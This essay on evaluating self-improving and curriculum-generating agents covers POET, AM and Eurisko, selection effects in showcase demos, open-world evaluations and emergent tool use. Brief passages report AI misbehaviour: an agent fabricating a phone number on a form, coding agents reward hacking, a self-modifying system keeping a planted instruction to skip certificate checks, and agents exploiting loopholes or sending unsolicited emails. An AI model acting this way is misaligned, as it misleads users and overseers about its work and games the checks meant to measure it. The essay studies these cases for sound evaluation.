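# Evaluating self-improving and curriculum-generating AI agents: what open-ended demonstrations can and cannot show

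## What are self-improving and curriculum-generating agents, and what can be claimed for them?

A self-improving agent is an AI program that, through its own activity, makes lasting changes to the numerical weights of its neural network, its stored memories and skills, or its code. A curriculum-generating agent is a learning system that produces or chooses its own training tasks, usually based on what it can already do. Some systems are both. Researchers call a process open-ended when they intend it to keep producing new tasks or behaviours with no fixed end point, and much of the work on both kinds of agent aims for this.

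The statistician I. J. Good wrote in the 1960s about machines that design more capable successors, and in 1987 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed programs that generate and evaluate modified versions of themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which Schmidhuber co-wrote, traces this history in detail. AI companies now plan to have AI systems help build the next ones, which they call "recursive self-improvement", though they disagree about what counts. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (September 2026), some companies include any feedback from an AI on how to improve a model, while others mean a process with no humans in it. Anthropic reported that its model Claude leads 26% of the company's model research and development, where "leads" means that Claude can do most of a given task from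 a high-level prompt, under human supervision.

Some researchers hope that these agents may lead to general intelligence or superintelligence, though whether a given demonstration supports that hope depends on exactly what it shows. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, place such agents one step before artificial superintelligence, but acknowledge that full autonomy is still an aspiration. Jiang (2023), in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, describes self-generated curricula as promising paths towards systems that approach general intelligence.

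### A maze agent

In this field, an agent is a program that observes an environment, acts in it and receives a score on tasks. One of Jiang's test cases is a maze on a 15-by-15 grid. A program chooses how many wall blocks to use, from 0 to 60, and places them at random. The agent sees only a 5-by-5 patch in front of it and has to find its way to a goal square.

The grid world and its rules are the environment, and one maze with its goal is a task (Jiang also calls it a level). An episode is a single attempt at a task, which ends when the agent reaches the goal or uses up its 250 steps. The reward is the agent's score for the episode. Reaching the goal in T steps gives a reward of 1 − 0.9 × (T/250), so an agent that needs 50 steps receives 0.82, and an agent that fails receives 0. The policy is the rule that turns what the agent has seen into its next action. Here the policy is a neural network,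 and training adjusts its weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

The program that scatters the walls is a task generator, but it doesn't create a curriculum, because its choices do not depend on how the agent is doing. It may rarely or never produce the mazes most useful for learning. In a later version of the experiment, which uses a method called ACCEL, the program starts with empty rooms, adds or removes walls, and keeps the mazes on which the agent seems to fall furthest short of what it could achieve. The mazes get harder as the agent improves.

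### How POET builds a curriculum

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes a system in which tasks and agents change together. A two-legged walker must cross a two-dimensional obstacle course. A few numbers specify each course's stump height, gap width, stair height, number of stairs and ground roughness. The walker earns points for moving forward, loses small amounts for tilting and for motor effort, and loses 100 points if it falls. A course counts as solved when the walker reaches the far end with at least 230 points.

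A run starts with a single pair, flat ground and an untrained neural network, and then repeats a loop.

1. Any course on which its own walker scores 200 or more can become a parent. The program copies parents at random and nudges some of their numbers (making the gaps 0.4 units wider, say) to produce up to 512 child courses. Each child starts with a copy of its parent's walker.
2. The program throws out every child course on which that walker scores below 50, as too hard, or above 300, as too easy.
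3. It ranks the remaining courses by novelty: the average distance between a course's numbers and those of the five most similar courses, past or present.
4. Taking the most novel first, it tries the other walkers on each new course, keeps the best one there, and applies the 50-to-300 test again. The main experiments kept 20 courses active, with the oldest dropping out to make room.
5. Every walker trains on its own course. The program scores 512 slightly altered versions of the network and shifts the weights towards the better ones.
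6. At intervals the program tries every walker on every other course. A visitor that beats the resident replaces it.

Wang and colleagues call the last step transfer. That word more often means better performance on tasks that played no part in learning, so "copying" is a safer name for what POET does. Copying can help a good deal. In one run, the walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle along without standing up. Its copy on a child course with small stumps eventually learned to stand and jump. At iteration 1,175, POET copied that upright walker back to the flat ground, where it later scored 349. The kneeling walker, trained alone for 3,000 iterations, reached 309.

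POET can eventually run out of harder courses, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, because the numbers that define a course have maximum values and the walker's body never changes. A follow-up paper, *Enhanced POET*, lists the limited problem space and the lack of any universal measure of progress among the factors that held the original back.

### What a self-improving agent can change

In POET the walkers' weights change, but the procedure that trains them stays as the programmers wrote it. Other systems can change more of themselves. Most of the recent ones are built around a large language model, and Ren and colleagues divide such an agent into the model's weights and the "scaffold" around them, which consists of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. The code that manages all this is more often called the harness. A change counts as self-improvement only if the agent's own activity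 causes it and it lasts beyond the task. A conversation history that disappears when the task ends does not qualify, however much it helped.

Changing the weights is slow and expensive, but it affects everything the model does. Adding to memory is cheaper, as is storing a skill, which is a routine the agent can reuse, such as a learned way of collecting wood in a game. Changes to the harness are usually quick and easy to undo. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent, changes its harness by editing its own source code. Some systems can also change the improver, the part that proposes the changes.

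Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, separate these with an imaginary coding agent that keeps submitting patches it has not tested. Suppose it adds a standing instruction to its prompt: run the tests first. Its behaviour changes, but the way it learns does not. Suppose instead that it rewrites the rule for choosing its training examples, so that it sees more corrected cases of missed tests. Now its later learning changes too. Or it could replace the procedure that writes such rules, swapping a simple adjustment based on failure counts for a search over several candidate rules, and use the new procedure from then on. Pu and colleagues reserve "recursive self-improvement" for systems that go this far. In their notation,

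(Bₜ₊₁, Uₜ₊₁) = Uₜ(Bₜ, hₜ₊₁, Fₜ₊₁),

where h is the policy, B the rules by which the agent learns, F the feedback, and U the procedure that updates those rules. U appears on both sides: the updater's output includes the next updater.

### Who sets the tasks, and who grades them

All these systems need a task setter, an agent and a grader. In the simple maze, a random program sets the tasks, the neural network attempts them and a fixed formula grades them. POET also uses a fixed formula to grade, and neither the walkers nor the course generator can change it, so a score of 230 means the same thing on the tenth day of a run as on the first. Ren and colleagues point out that Eurisko, a 1980s program that revised its own problem-solving rules, depended heavily on its human user to judge the results and discard bad ideas. A single language model can fill all three roles.

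A score is only as informative as the tasks and grading behind it, so it matters who or what sets the tasks and grades the results. POET's filter admits only courses that some current walker can already partly manage. A high success rate on courses that pass such a filter is therefore partly a result of the filter. Pu and colleagues warn that if a system can revise its own grading criteria, a higher score may reflect a change in what is being measured.

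A bad task setter can also cause harm that persists after its tasks are removed. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system that edits both a task-solving agent and its own improvement procedure. The experimenters inserted tasks that used self-signed security certificates. The system then added a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on new, harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks.

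### Six claims

Someone who watches a video of a POET walker clearing a wide gap could come away believing any of six things:

- occurrence: it happened once;
- reliability: it happens at a stated rate;
- cause: the learning process produced it;
- transfer: it holds on tasks not used for learning or selection;
- generality: it holds across a broad range of tasks;
- compounding: the system is getting better at improving.

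An agent filmed completing a task may still fail at it in most attempts. Jiang used ACCEL to train walkers to handle many courses, then tested them on six of the hardest course types that POET had produced. Nine of the ten independently trained walkers finished at least one of the six at least once in 100 trials, but the average success rates ranged from 0% to 12%.

The test was hard because every trial drew a new course from the same settings, whereas POET had fixed the random seed and trained each walker on a single version. A POET walker also behaves identically every time, so once it has solved its own course, it always will. Its reliability on another course with equally wide gaps is unknown, so a success rate means little without a description of the courses it covers.

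A claim about cause needs evidence of what would have happened without the process, and POET's evidence on this is good. Wang and colleagues trained new walkers directly on courses that POET had solved, five times per course and for up to 16,000 training steps. The best scores on the gap, rough-ground and stump courses were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, far below 230, because the walkers learned to avoid the penalty for falling by stopping in front of the obstacles. In a second control, the researchers moved walkers from flat ground towards the target course in small steps. The walkers often managed the easiest class of target but fell short on the harder ones. When the researchers switched off copying between courses, POET solved none of the hardest class.

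The comparison favours POET because every target was a course it had already solved. The step-by-step control also received only as much training as POET had spent on the successful line of ancestors, excluding what the run spent on its other courses. So the experiments show that POET reaches courses the simpler methods miss, but not that it is the best way to reach a course chosen in advance. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot guarantee reaching such a course.

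None of this concerns transfer, because each POET walker is a specialist on its own terrain. Jiang's maze agents were tested on larger mazes than they had trained on. After training with ACCEL on 15-by-15 mazes, they solved 53% of mazes on a 51-by-51 grid, compared with 25% for the next best method, but only about 8% on a 101-by-101 grid. This is real but limited transfer, and it is weak evidence of generality because the successful agents were roughly following the walls, which works in mazes of this type but is of little use elsewhere. The developers of XLand, a generated world of three-dimensional games, made a bolder claim, calling their agents "generally capable".

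A system can also become more reliable without becoming more general. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) shows that an agent can find acceptable solutions more often without expanding the range of tasks for which it could in principle get a solution accepted. For instance, taking a majority vote over repeated independent checks makes the verdicts more dependable but adds no new tasks to that range.

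Compounding is the hardest of the six to establish, because a fixed improver can also keep raising an agent's performance for a long time. Compounding requires the improver itself to get better, and a stronger final agent is not enough to show which part of the system changed. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) explains that two improvers must be compared from the same starting point, with the same resources and the same tests. *Hyperagents* (2026) reports roughly this kind of comparison. Agents that had improved in earlier runs then improved at grading olympiad mathematics, and their median result was higher than that of agents starting fresh, but the difference was not statistically significant, so compounding remains possible but unproven.

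The six claims are distinct but not wholly independent. Anything with a success rate above zero has happened at least once, and generality implies some transfer. The reverse inferences do not hold, and demonstrations tend to mislead when people offer a clip as evidence of reliability, a training curve as evidence of transfer, or a strong final agent as evidence of compounding. The table matches the usual kinds of evidence to the claims they can bear on.

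| Evidence | Claims it can bear on | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Clip chosen by the developers | Occurrence | The clip is genuine and unedited |
| Full log of all attempts | Occurrence, reliability | The log includes the failures |
| Training curve | Reliability on the training tasks | The tasks and the grading stay comparable over time |
| Held-out score | Reliability, transfer; generality if the tasks are varied enough | The tasks played no part in training, self-modification or selection |
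| Controlled comparison | Cause; compounding if it compares old and new improvers | Equal starting points and budgets, with repeated runs |

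## What does a showcase log, video or single long run prove?

Douglas Lenat built two discovery programs in the 1970s and 1980s, first AM (short for Automated Mathematician) and then Eurisko. Both became famous through reports of what they had found, and researchers argued for years about how much of the credit belonged to the programs. The dispute is still instructive, partly because Lenat was unusually frank about his own contribution to the results.

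### AM's discoveries

AM began with about a hundred elementary concepts from set theory and had no fixed goal. It kept a prioritized list of tasks, such as finding examples of a concept. It took the top task, applied any relevant heuristics (rules of thumb that Lenat had written), and added any new concepts and tasks that resulted. Under one heuristic, if some examples of a concept C were also examples of a concept D, AM defined a new concept for the overlap.

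Lenat (1977), in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics*, reported that AM rediscovered hundreds of common concepts in one hour, including the natural numbers and arithmetic. He also listed theorems, such as unique factorization (every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way). But AM had only trivial means of formal reasoning, so these "theorems" were patterns it had found in examples, which mathematicians had proved long before.

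Lenat's longer assessment, *Evaluating AM* (1978), gives more modest figures. Of 200 new concepts, he judged about 130 to be reasonable things to explore and about two dozen to be significant. He called the remaining sixty or seventy "real losers". One tested whether two objects were equal and then inserted the answer, true or false, into a third. Two of AM's ideas were new to Lenat, but the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had already defined one of them, numbers with unusually many divisors, in 1915. Someone who saw only the two dozen significant concepts would think much better of AM than someone who saw all 200.

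The human contribution is harder to measure. According to *Evaluating AM*, all the reported discoveries came from unguided runs, but the best of them were fully developed only when a human worked on them by hand. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987), who had partly rebuilt AM, examined its most celebrated step, from sets to numbers. AM started with a test of whether two lists were equal and loosened it into a test of whether they had the same length. A heuristic called CANONIZE then replaced every element with the same symbol, T, so that any two lists of the same length became identical. A list of three Ts can stand for the number three, but it was Lenat who made that connection when he named these objects "Numbers".

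CANONIZE fired only once, at the most impressive moment of the run, which makes it look as if its author might have written it for that moment. Haase's less suspicious explanation is that CANONIZE could not further process the objects it produced. A log of the run would look the same under both explanations.

### What the critics found

Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, chose the program as an example of a wider problem in AI, where researchers were building large, impressive programs without stating clearly what theory the programs embodied. They warn in their introduction, reprinted by Partridge (1990) in *AM*, that a written theory may not match the program in detail, and that a theory can escape other kinds of scrutiny because its program is impressive.

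They compared Lenat's simple outline of AM with his detailed descriptions of its rules, apparently without access to the code, and found that the two did not match well. Lenat had written that AM's whole control structure was to pick the top task and try to carry it out. But some heuristics did not exist as separate rules, and some relied on undefined terms such as "structurally similar". Another raised the priority of anything the user had recently mentioned, which let the user steer the program. Much of the discovery could have happened in unexplained procedures.

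Lenat accepted a good deal of this. He had often coded several related rules as one, so AM had closer to 150 rules than the published 243, some of them very large. He maintained that he had described the control structure accurately and that the complexity lay in the rules. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), he and John Seely Brown conceded more. AM worked by creating and modifying short Lisp programs, and they agreed that any system that generates enough of these will produce some that an observer can read as equally sophisticated mathematics. They found this interesting and suggested looking for other languages in which short random programs tend to be useful.

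If they were right, much of AM's success came from the space it searched, and a far cruder search might have done nearly as well. Dietterich (1987), in *Lenat's AM program*, went further and suspected that neither the heuristics nor Lisp mattered much. He hypothesized that AM's ways of building new concepts from old ones led to so much interesting mathematics that a brute-force search would find it too, with a tolerable amount of extra computation. He had some evidence for this, because Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, had applied a set of concept-building operations by brute force and obtained addition, multiplication, division, square roots and logarithms, among others.

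Shen's experiment is the kind of baseline that AM's log lacked. It isn't conclusive, because Shen chose his operations knowing what AM had found, and they reproduced only part of it. Dietterich called AM a success in its behaviour but a methodological failure, because more than ten years later nobody had rigorously tested the competing explanations of why it worked. One obvious test was to record what each heuristic contributed. Lenat had wanted to do this, but he had interwoven so many heuristics in the code that he could not easily trace them separately. Ritchie (1991) observed in *Learning from am* that very little later research had built on the apparent breakthrough.

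### Eurisko and the Traveller tournaments

Getting Eurisko to revise its own heuristics was harder than Lenat expected. Lenat explains in *EURISKO* (1983) that the small edits to Lisp code that had produced good mathematics in AM almost always produced useless rules when applied to heuristics, so he had to design a new language for expressing them. Eurisko could also edit the code that controlled it, but its attempts always caused bugs.

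Eurisko's best-known success was in a fleet-battle version of the science-fiction game Traveller. Players designed fleets of up to 100 ships, choosing about 50 numbers for each ship, and then fought with them. Lenat gave Eurisko a sensible conventional fleet of twenty large ships. The program altered it, simulated battles between different versions, and turned the differences between winners and losers into new design rules. After 1,300 hours of computing, it had a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. The fleet won the 1981 tournament. The organisers changed the rules, and Lenat and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a new design.

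Lenat went through the results about every 12 hours of machine time, removing heuristics he considered invalid and rewarding those he liked. He credited the win "about 60/40% Lenat/EURISKO" and added that neither could have won alone. By his account, the program came up with all the innovative designs and recognised the importance of most of them, while he noticed the others and caught errors that would have wasted much time.

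This is more candid than most reports, but the 60/40 split is still one participant's estimate. To measure it, someone would have had to run Eurisko without Lenat, and give Lenat a plain battle simulator and the same number of hours. The wins show that the fleets were very good under the tournament's rules, because the opponents were trying to beat them, but they show much less about naval design. Lenat acknowledged that Eurisko had mostly found loopholes. Under one rule, for example, the first hit on a ship's crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

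The second win adds a little evidence of transfer. In 1981 Eurisko had found the heuristic that the best choice is usually nearly, but not quite, extreme. The 1982 rules made many of its old designs illegal or useless, but this heuristic quickly led it to a ship with almost no defences, which filled a key role in the new fleet. However, the two games were very similar, and Lenat was again involved.

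### How many attempts lie behind a success?

Eurisko won in public, against opponents whom Lenat had not selected. Viewers of a video released by an agent's developers usually have no idea how many failures went unseen, and a small amount of arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

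P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

An agent that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. Its developers will very probably have a success to show, even though most attempts fail.

| Attempts | Agent succeeds 1% of the time | 5% of the time | 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 89% |
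| 50 | 39% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 200 | 87% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

*Chance of at least one success to show*

After 50 attempts, an agent that succeeds 5% of the time has a 92% chance of having produced at least one good clip, while an agent that succeeds 80% of the time is practically certain to have done so. A good clip is therefore almost useless for telling which agent made it. If each agent had made a single attempt, announced in advance, the better one would have been 16 times as likely to succeed, and a video of a success would be real evidence that it came from the better agent.

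One success in one declared attempt is weak evidence about an agent's actual success rate. A 95% lower confidence bound excludes success rates so low that a result this good would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time has a 5% chance of succeeding on its first attempt, so a single success excludes only rates below 5%. For n successes in n attempts, the lower bound is 0.05^(1/n), which is 55% after five and 74% after ten. Establishing a rate above 90% this way takes 29 successes in a row.

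A complete log with many failures can be more informative than a clip that shows only a success, because readers can use the log to estimate the success rate. If the log contains one success in 50 attempts, the best estimate of the rate is 2%, with a 95% upper bound of about 9%.

Viewers can easily undercount the attempts behind a demonstration. Developers may test several prompts, restart a run that begins badly, or choose the most striking of 200 tasks. They may also train the agent from several seeds and film the best one. The success rates of Jiang's ten walkers varied widely although only their seeds differed, so a film of the best one would have made the method look better than it was. Such selection need not be dishonest, since choosing the best example is a natural way to make a video. The same caution applies to videos of newer agents such as SIMA 2, which plays three-dimensional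 games. To estimate reliability, a viewer needs to know the number of attempts, including the discarded ones, and how the example was chosen.

Human help changes the odds just as much, even when a person steps in only once or twice. If an agent gets each step of a 20-step job right 90% of the time, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the job, it will finish 0.9²⁰ of its runs on its own, or about 12%. If a person can repair up to two mistakes per run, the figure rises to 68%.

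The actions in a single long run aren't independent evidence, even if there are thousands of them, because they share one seed and one starting point, and what the agent stores early on affects what it does later. In one of Lenat's experiments, removing the concept of equality stopped AM from ever reaching numbers. All of its arithmetic depended on that one concept, so counting each arithmetical discovery as a separate success would greatly overstate the evidence. To find out how often a process reaches such discoveries, researchers have to restart it several times.

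### When one success is enough

These concerns don't matter for some claims. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis that its AI had produced, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). Many results in computer science had depended on this conjecture. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. The conjecture states that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. Refuting it requires an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than this for every c, and a proof that the algorithm works.

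The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that the result came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a small program checks every logical step. Other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The hypothesis would still be false if the system had failed ten thousand times beforehand or if a human had supplied half the ideas. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended claim, which is far easier than judging the system that found the proof.

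The proof does not show how reliably the system can produce such results, because it does not record how many other open problems the system failed on, what those failures cost or how much human guidance it had. There is some further evidence about human guidance. Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) that an internal Claude model had found the core of its own refutation on October 16, ten days before OpenAI's release, with no human input. Two companies' systems reached the same result, which makes a fluke less likely. But this is only one problem, and each company chose what to publish, so the success rate on problems of this difficulty remains unknown.

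An automatic checker also makes an unreliable system much more useful. If 1% of a system's attempts produce a valid proof, users who run it 300 times have a 95% chance of getting at least one, and the checker will find it. Each valid proof takes 100 attempts on average (1/p, where p is the success rate). At $1,000 an attempt, that is $100,000 per proof, which might be worth paying for a famous problem but not for a routine one. Without a checker, someone would have to read all 300 or so arguments to find the perhaps three that were right.

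Lenat's fleets could also be checked, by entering them in the tournament. A compiler, which translates source code into instructions that a computer can run, can only be partly checked. Testers can give it thousands of programs and see whether the translations work, but passing these tests does not guarantee that it handles every program correctly, or that anyone could maintain its code.

### The case for small samples

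Many real jobs have no good checker, take days and cost too much to repeat hundreds of times. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) defend testing agents on a few such jobs anyway. They define an open-world evaluation as a long, messy task, usually in a real setting, that people assess mainly by studying what the agent did. Humans may help when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested. The researchers acknowledge that such tests often have a sample size of one and that nobody can reproduce them exactly.

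Their case begins with the faults of benchmarks, the large sets of automatically graded tasks behind most claims about AI progress. Benchmarks can overstate ability because developers can train towards any task specified precisely enough to grade, and because test questions, or close paraphrases of them, leak into training data. An automatic grader may also accept work that a professional would not. Many solutions that pass the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, would not satisfy the software's maintainers.

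Benchmarks can also understate ability. An agent may fail because of a CAPTCHA, a website's rate limit or a badly designed button, even though it could have done the task itself. Evaluators running hundreds of tasks have to keep the budget for each one small. A benchmark score is therefore an average under low-budget, rigid conditions. Kapoor and colleagues want to know what an agent can achieve with plenty of money and some help, as an early warning of what agents may soon do widely.

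That is a good reason to accept a single success if the claim is only that the task is possible. Kapoor and colleagues describe the aim as finding the "upper bound" of ability, which could mislead, because a success shows only that the agent's best is at least this good. One failure doesn't establish the limit either, since a better harness or a larger budget might have changed the outcome. A handful of runs also can't rank two models, because results may vary more between runs of the same model than between the two models. Kapoor and colleagues make the same point, and present these evaluations as a complement to benchmarks.

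### An app in the App Store

In the first CRUX experiment, part of a project to run such evaluations regularly, the researchers asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They were less interested in the programming than in the paperwork around it, such as certificates, a privacy policy, compliance forms and Apple's review. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in a harness called OpenClaw, with its own virtual Mac and accounts for email, code storage and Apple's developer services. The researchers told it that this was an evaluation and that they would count avoidable requests for human help.

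The agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, completed the forms and submitted everything in about 45 minutes. Apple approved the app ten days later. The project cost about $1,000. The agent spent only $25 of that on development and submission, and nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through, it handed these checks to subagents and shortened its daily memory files, unprompted, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

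People intervened five times. Kapoor and colleagues attribute four interventions to Apple's rules or to infrastructure, including a harness crash, and one to the agent, which had lost track of the credentials they had given it. In the logs, they also found that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one, which nobody had noticed at the time. The finished app had a sound switch that did nothing, and its store screenshot had visible formatting errors. Apple still approved the app, so approval is only a rough check on quality.

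The experiment is strong evidence that an agent can get an app through this process with a little help, and the warning to Apple about mass-produced submissions seems justified. It is very weak evidence of reliability, because it was a single attempt that counts as a success only if help is allowed. The researchers acknowledge that classifying the crash as an infrastructure failure was a judgement call. That classification makes more sense when evaluating the model than when evaluating the whole system, because the agent stops working for the customer whichever part fails. Apple's reviewers raised no substantive objections, so the experiment did not test how the agent would have handled a rejection.

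A report of success alone would have left out the invented number. The test may even have partly caused the invention, because an agent that expects to lose marks for asking questions has a reason to make up the answer.

### A compiler and a browser

Two larger demonstrations from early 2026 drew more attention. In an essay version of their paper, Kapoor and colleagues describe how Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had Claude agents write a compiler for the C programming language from scratch, for roughly $20,000. The compiler could build the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and passed a large fraction of the standard test suites. The agents were good at generating code systematically and improving it in response to tests, but they struggled with complex optimisation and subtle violations of the language's specification.

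Enthusiasts saw months of expert engineering done in days. Critics found the compiler worse than what a competent compiler engineer would have written, and the project's public issue list documents technical deficiencies. Both can be right, because the compiler was remarkable compared with what agents had done before but poor compared with software that people rely on. Its successful compilation of Linux is evidence that it works, but little evidence of its maintainability or speed. The result also doesn't establish how well the agents would do on a less familiar task, since the source code of many C compilers is public and the model had very probably seen some of it in training.

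The browser is a weaker case. Wilson Lin of Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, coordinated hundreds of GPT-5.2 agents that worked without interruption for a week. They wrote more than a million lines of code, including their own engine for drawing web pages. The browser could display simple websites but was far from ready for real use, and here too the public issue list records technical faults. The line count measures output, and a good browser with half as many lines would have been a greater achievement. The experiment is better evidence about coordination, because hundreds of agents kept a shared project going for a week and the record shows how such projects go wrong.

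Kapoor and colleagues attribute much of the argument over both projects to a failure to specify what the projects were meant to measure. They recommend that evaluators state which ability a test measures and what success would imply. If Carlini's and Lin's reports had separated "agents can sustain long projects" from "agents can produce dependable software", their evidence would have strongly supported the first claim but only weakly supported the second.

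### Rules for logs and interventions

If people may help an agent, readers need to know exactly what they did. Kapoor and colleagues ask evaluators to record when, why and how anyone intervened, and to explain which obstacles they considered incidental. In another experiment in their survey, Dimitris Papailiopoulos and collaborators asked two coding agents to train a neural network to act as a general-purpose computer. On their own, both agents failed and resorted to reward hacking, raising the measured score without doing the task. With human guidance, one of them succeeded, and its network solved multi-step computations of a kind it had not seen in training. An accurate report of the guided run alone would have misled readers about what the agent could do by itself.

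They also want evaluators to study the logs closely and publish them. Outsiders still cannot repeat the run, but they can check the evaluators' claims against the logs and look for things the evaluators missed. A full record also preserves the dull parts that a highlights video leaves out. When Anthropic broadcast Claude playing Pokémon Red in 2025, viewers could watch the model remain stuck in one place for nearly 80 hours.

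The logs of a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and anyone reading them may miss important events. Kapoor and colleagues therefore suggest adding a second agent that watches the first and raises an alarm during the run. In AI Village, a project in which several agents pursue open-ended goals together, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails, a problem better caught before the emails go out.

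Their advice to hold dry runs first is sensible, since a faulty set-up can spoil an expensive test. It also allows selection, because a dry run that goes well can easily become the main run. The CRUX team avoided this by stopping both of its dry runs before submission and reporting them, along with the eight hours of work and $50 that the set-up took. Their last rule is to report costs and, where possible, a success rate per dollar or the chance of at least one success in k attempts. The second figure is the one in the table above, but reported with the number of attempts. They judge that almost every published open-world evaluation lacks at least one of four basics: a clear definition of what it measures, a record of interventions, public logs, or cost reported alongside ability.

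## When does surprising behaviour justify a claim of emergent intelligence?

People can disagree about what an agent's behaviour means even when the log is complete and accurate. If an agent does something striking that nobody asked for, its developers often call the behaviour "emergent", and many readers take that as a sign of intelligence. The word has at least three meanings in this field, and each needs different evidence.

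Some researchers call a behaviour emergent if nobody rewarded it directly. To support this claim, they have to publish the full reward function, including any small bonuses and penalties, and show that no part of it rewarded the behaviour itself. Others call a behaviour emergent if the agent's designers did not foresee it. The best evidence for that is a list of expected behaviours written before the run, because people easily misremember what they expected.

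The third meaning comes from research on language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Claiming emergence in this sense requires testing a series of models of different sizes in the same way, with some assurance that the scoring method did not produce the jump in performance.

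A behaviour can be emergent in one of these senses but not the others. None of them implies intelligence, since ordinary software bugs are usually both unrewarded and unforeseen.

### The hide-and-seek agents

The best-known example is *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), in which Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. An autocurriculum is a series of challenges that agents create for one another as they improve. The agents could move around an arena with walls, movable boxes and ramps, grab objects and lock them in place.

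Hiders received +1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them. Seekers received the opposite. The only other term in the reward was a penalty for straying too far from the play area. At the start of each game, the seekers could not move and neither team received a reward, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Training produced six strategies, one after another.

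1. The seekers chased and the hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders pushed boxes together or against walls, locked them and hid behind them.
3. About 75 million episodes later, the seekers began to push ramps up to these shelters and climb in.
4. Some 10 million episodes after that, the hiders used the preparation time to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there.
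5. At about 380 million episodes in total, the seekers started taking a box to a locked ramp, climbing from the ramp onto the box and "surfing" it to the shelter.
6. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built.

The shelters are barely emergent in the first sense. The reward function had no term for boxes, but it rewarded hiders for being out of sight, and the designers had supplied movable boxes, a way to lock them in place and time to build. Hiding behind boxes was therefore indirectly rewarded from the start, though the agents still had to discover it.

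Box surfing is the better case for the second sense, because Baker and colleagues had expected the contest to end with the locked ramps. It works because the simulation lets an agent push itself along while standing on a box it is holding. Surfing exploits a loophole in the rules, as Eurisko's warships did. OpenAI acknowledges that agents quite often exploit an environment or its physics in ways the designers did not intend.

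The third sense does not apply, because the experiment did not compare models of increasing size. However, the batch size, meaning the amount of experience used for each training update, affected how far the agents progressed. With the two smallest batch sizes, 8,000 and 16,000, the agents never reached the fourth strategy in the time allowed. Agents also went through fewer stages when the researchers varied the arena less from game to game.

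Some evidence suggests that competition caused the behaviour. The researchers trained other agents, without opponents, to seek out situations they had rarely visited. These agents also moved objects around, but without any apparent purpose. Because that comparison relies on people judging what looks purposeful, the researchers also tested what the hide-and-seek agents could do in other settings.

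### What "tool use" can mean

In the weakest sense, an agent uses a tool if it moves an object and does better as a result. The hide-and-seek agents clearly did this. A stronger sense requires the agent to choose the object for its effect, so that it ignores a ramp that doesn't help and uses another object that does. An even stronger sense requires the agent to be able to use the same object for a new goal.

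The agents had a lot of help with the weak sense. They received data about the objects rather than camera images, so they did not have to learn to recognise a ramp by sight. They could also fasten a box with a single ready-made action.

The evidence on emergent intelligence in the strongest sense comes from five transfer tests. Researchers trained the hide-and-seek agents further on new tasks and compared them with untrained agents and with the agents that had learned by seeking rare situations.

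| New task | Result for the hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|
| Remember how many objects have moved out of sight | Slightly worse than the exploring agents |
| Lock a box and return to the start | Slightly better than both |
| Lock several boxes in the right order | Slightly better than both |
| Move boxes to marked positions | Slightly better than both |
| Build a shelter around an object | Same final score as untrained agents, but slightly slower to learn |

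The last result is the most informative because these agents had already built shelters in millions of games of hide-and-seek. That experience gave them no advantage when the goal was to protect an object instead of themselves. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were too closely tied to the original game to be easily adapted. Agents with later strategies did not always transfer better. On the counting task, agents saved during the first stage, when they were only running and chasing, did best.

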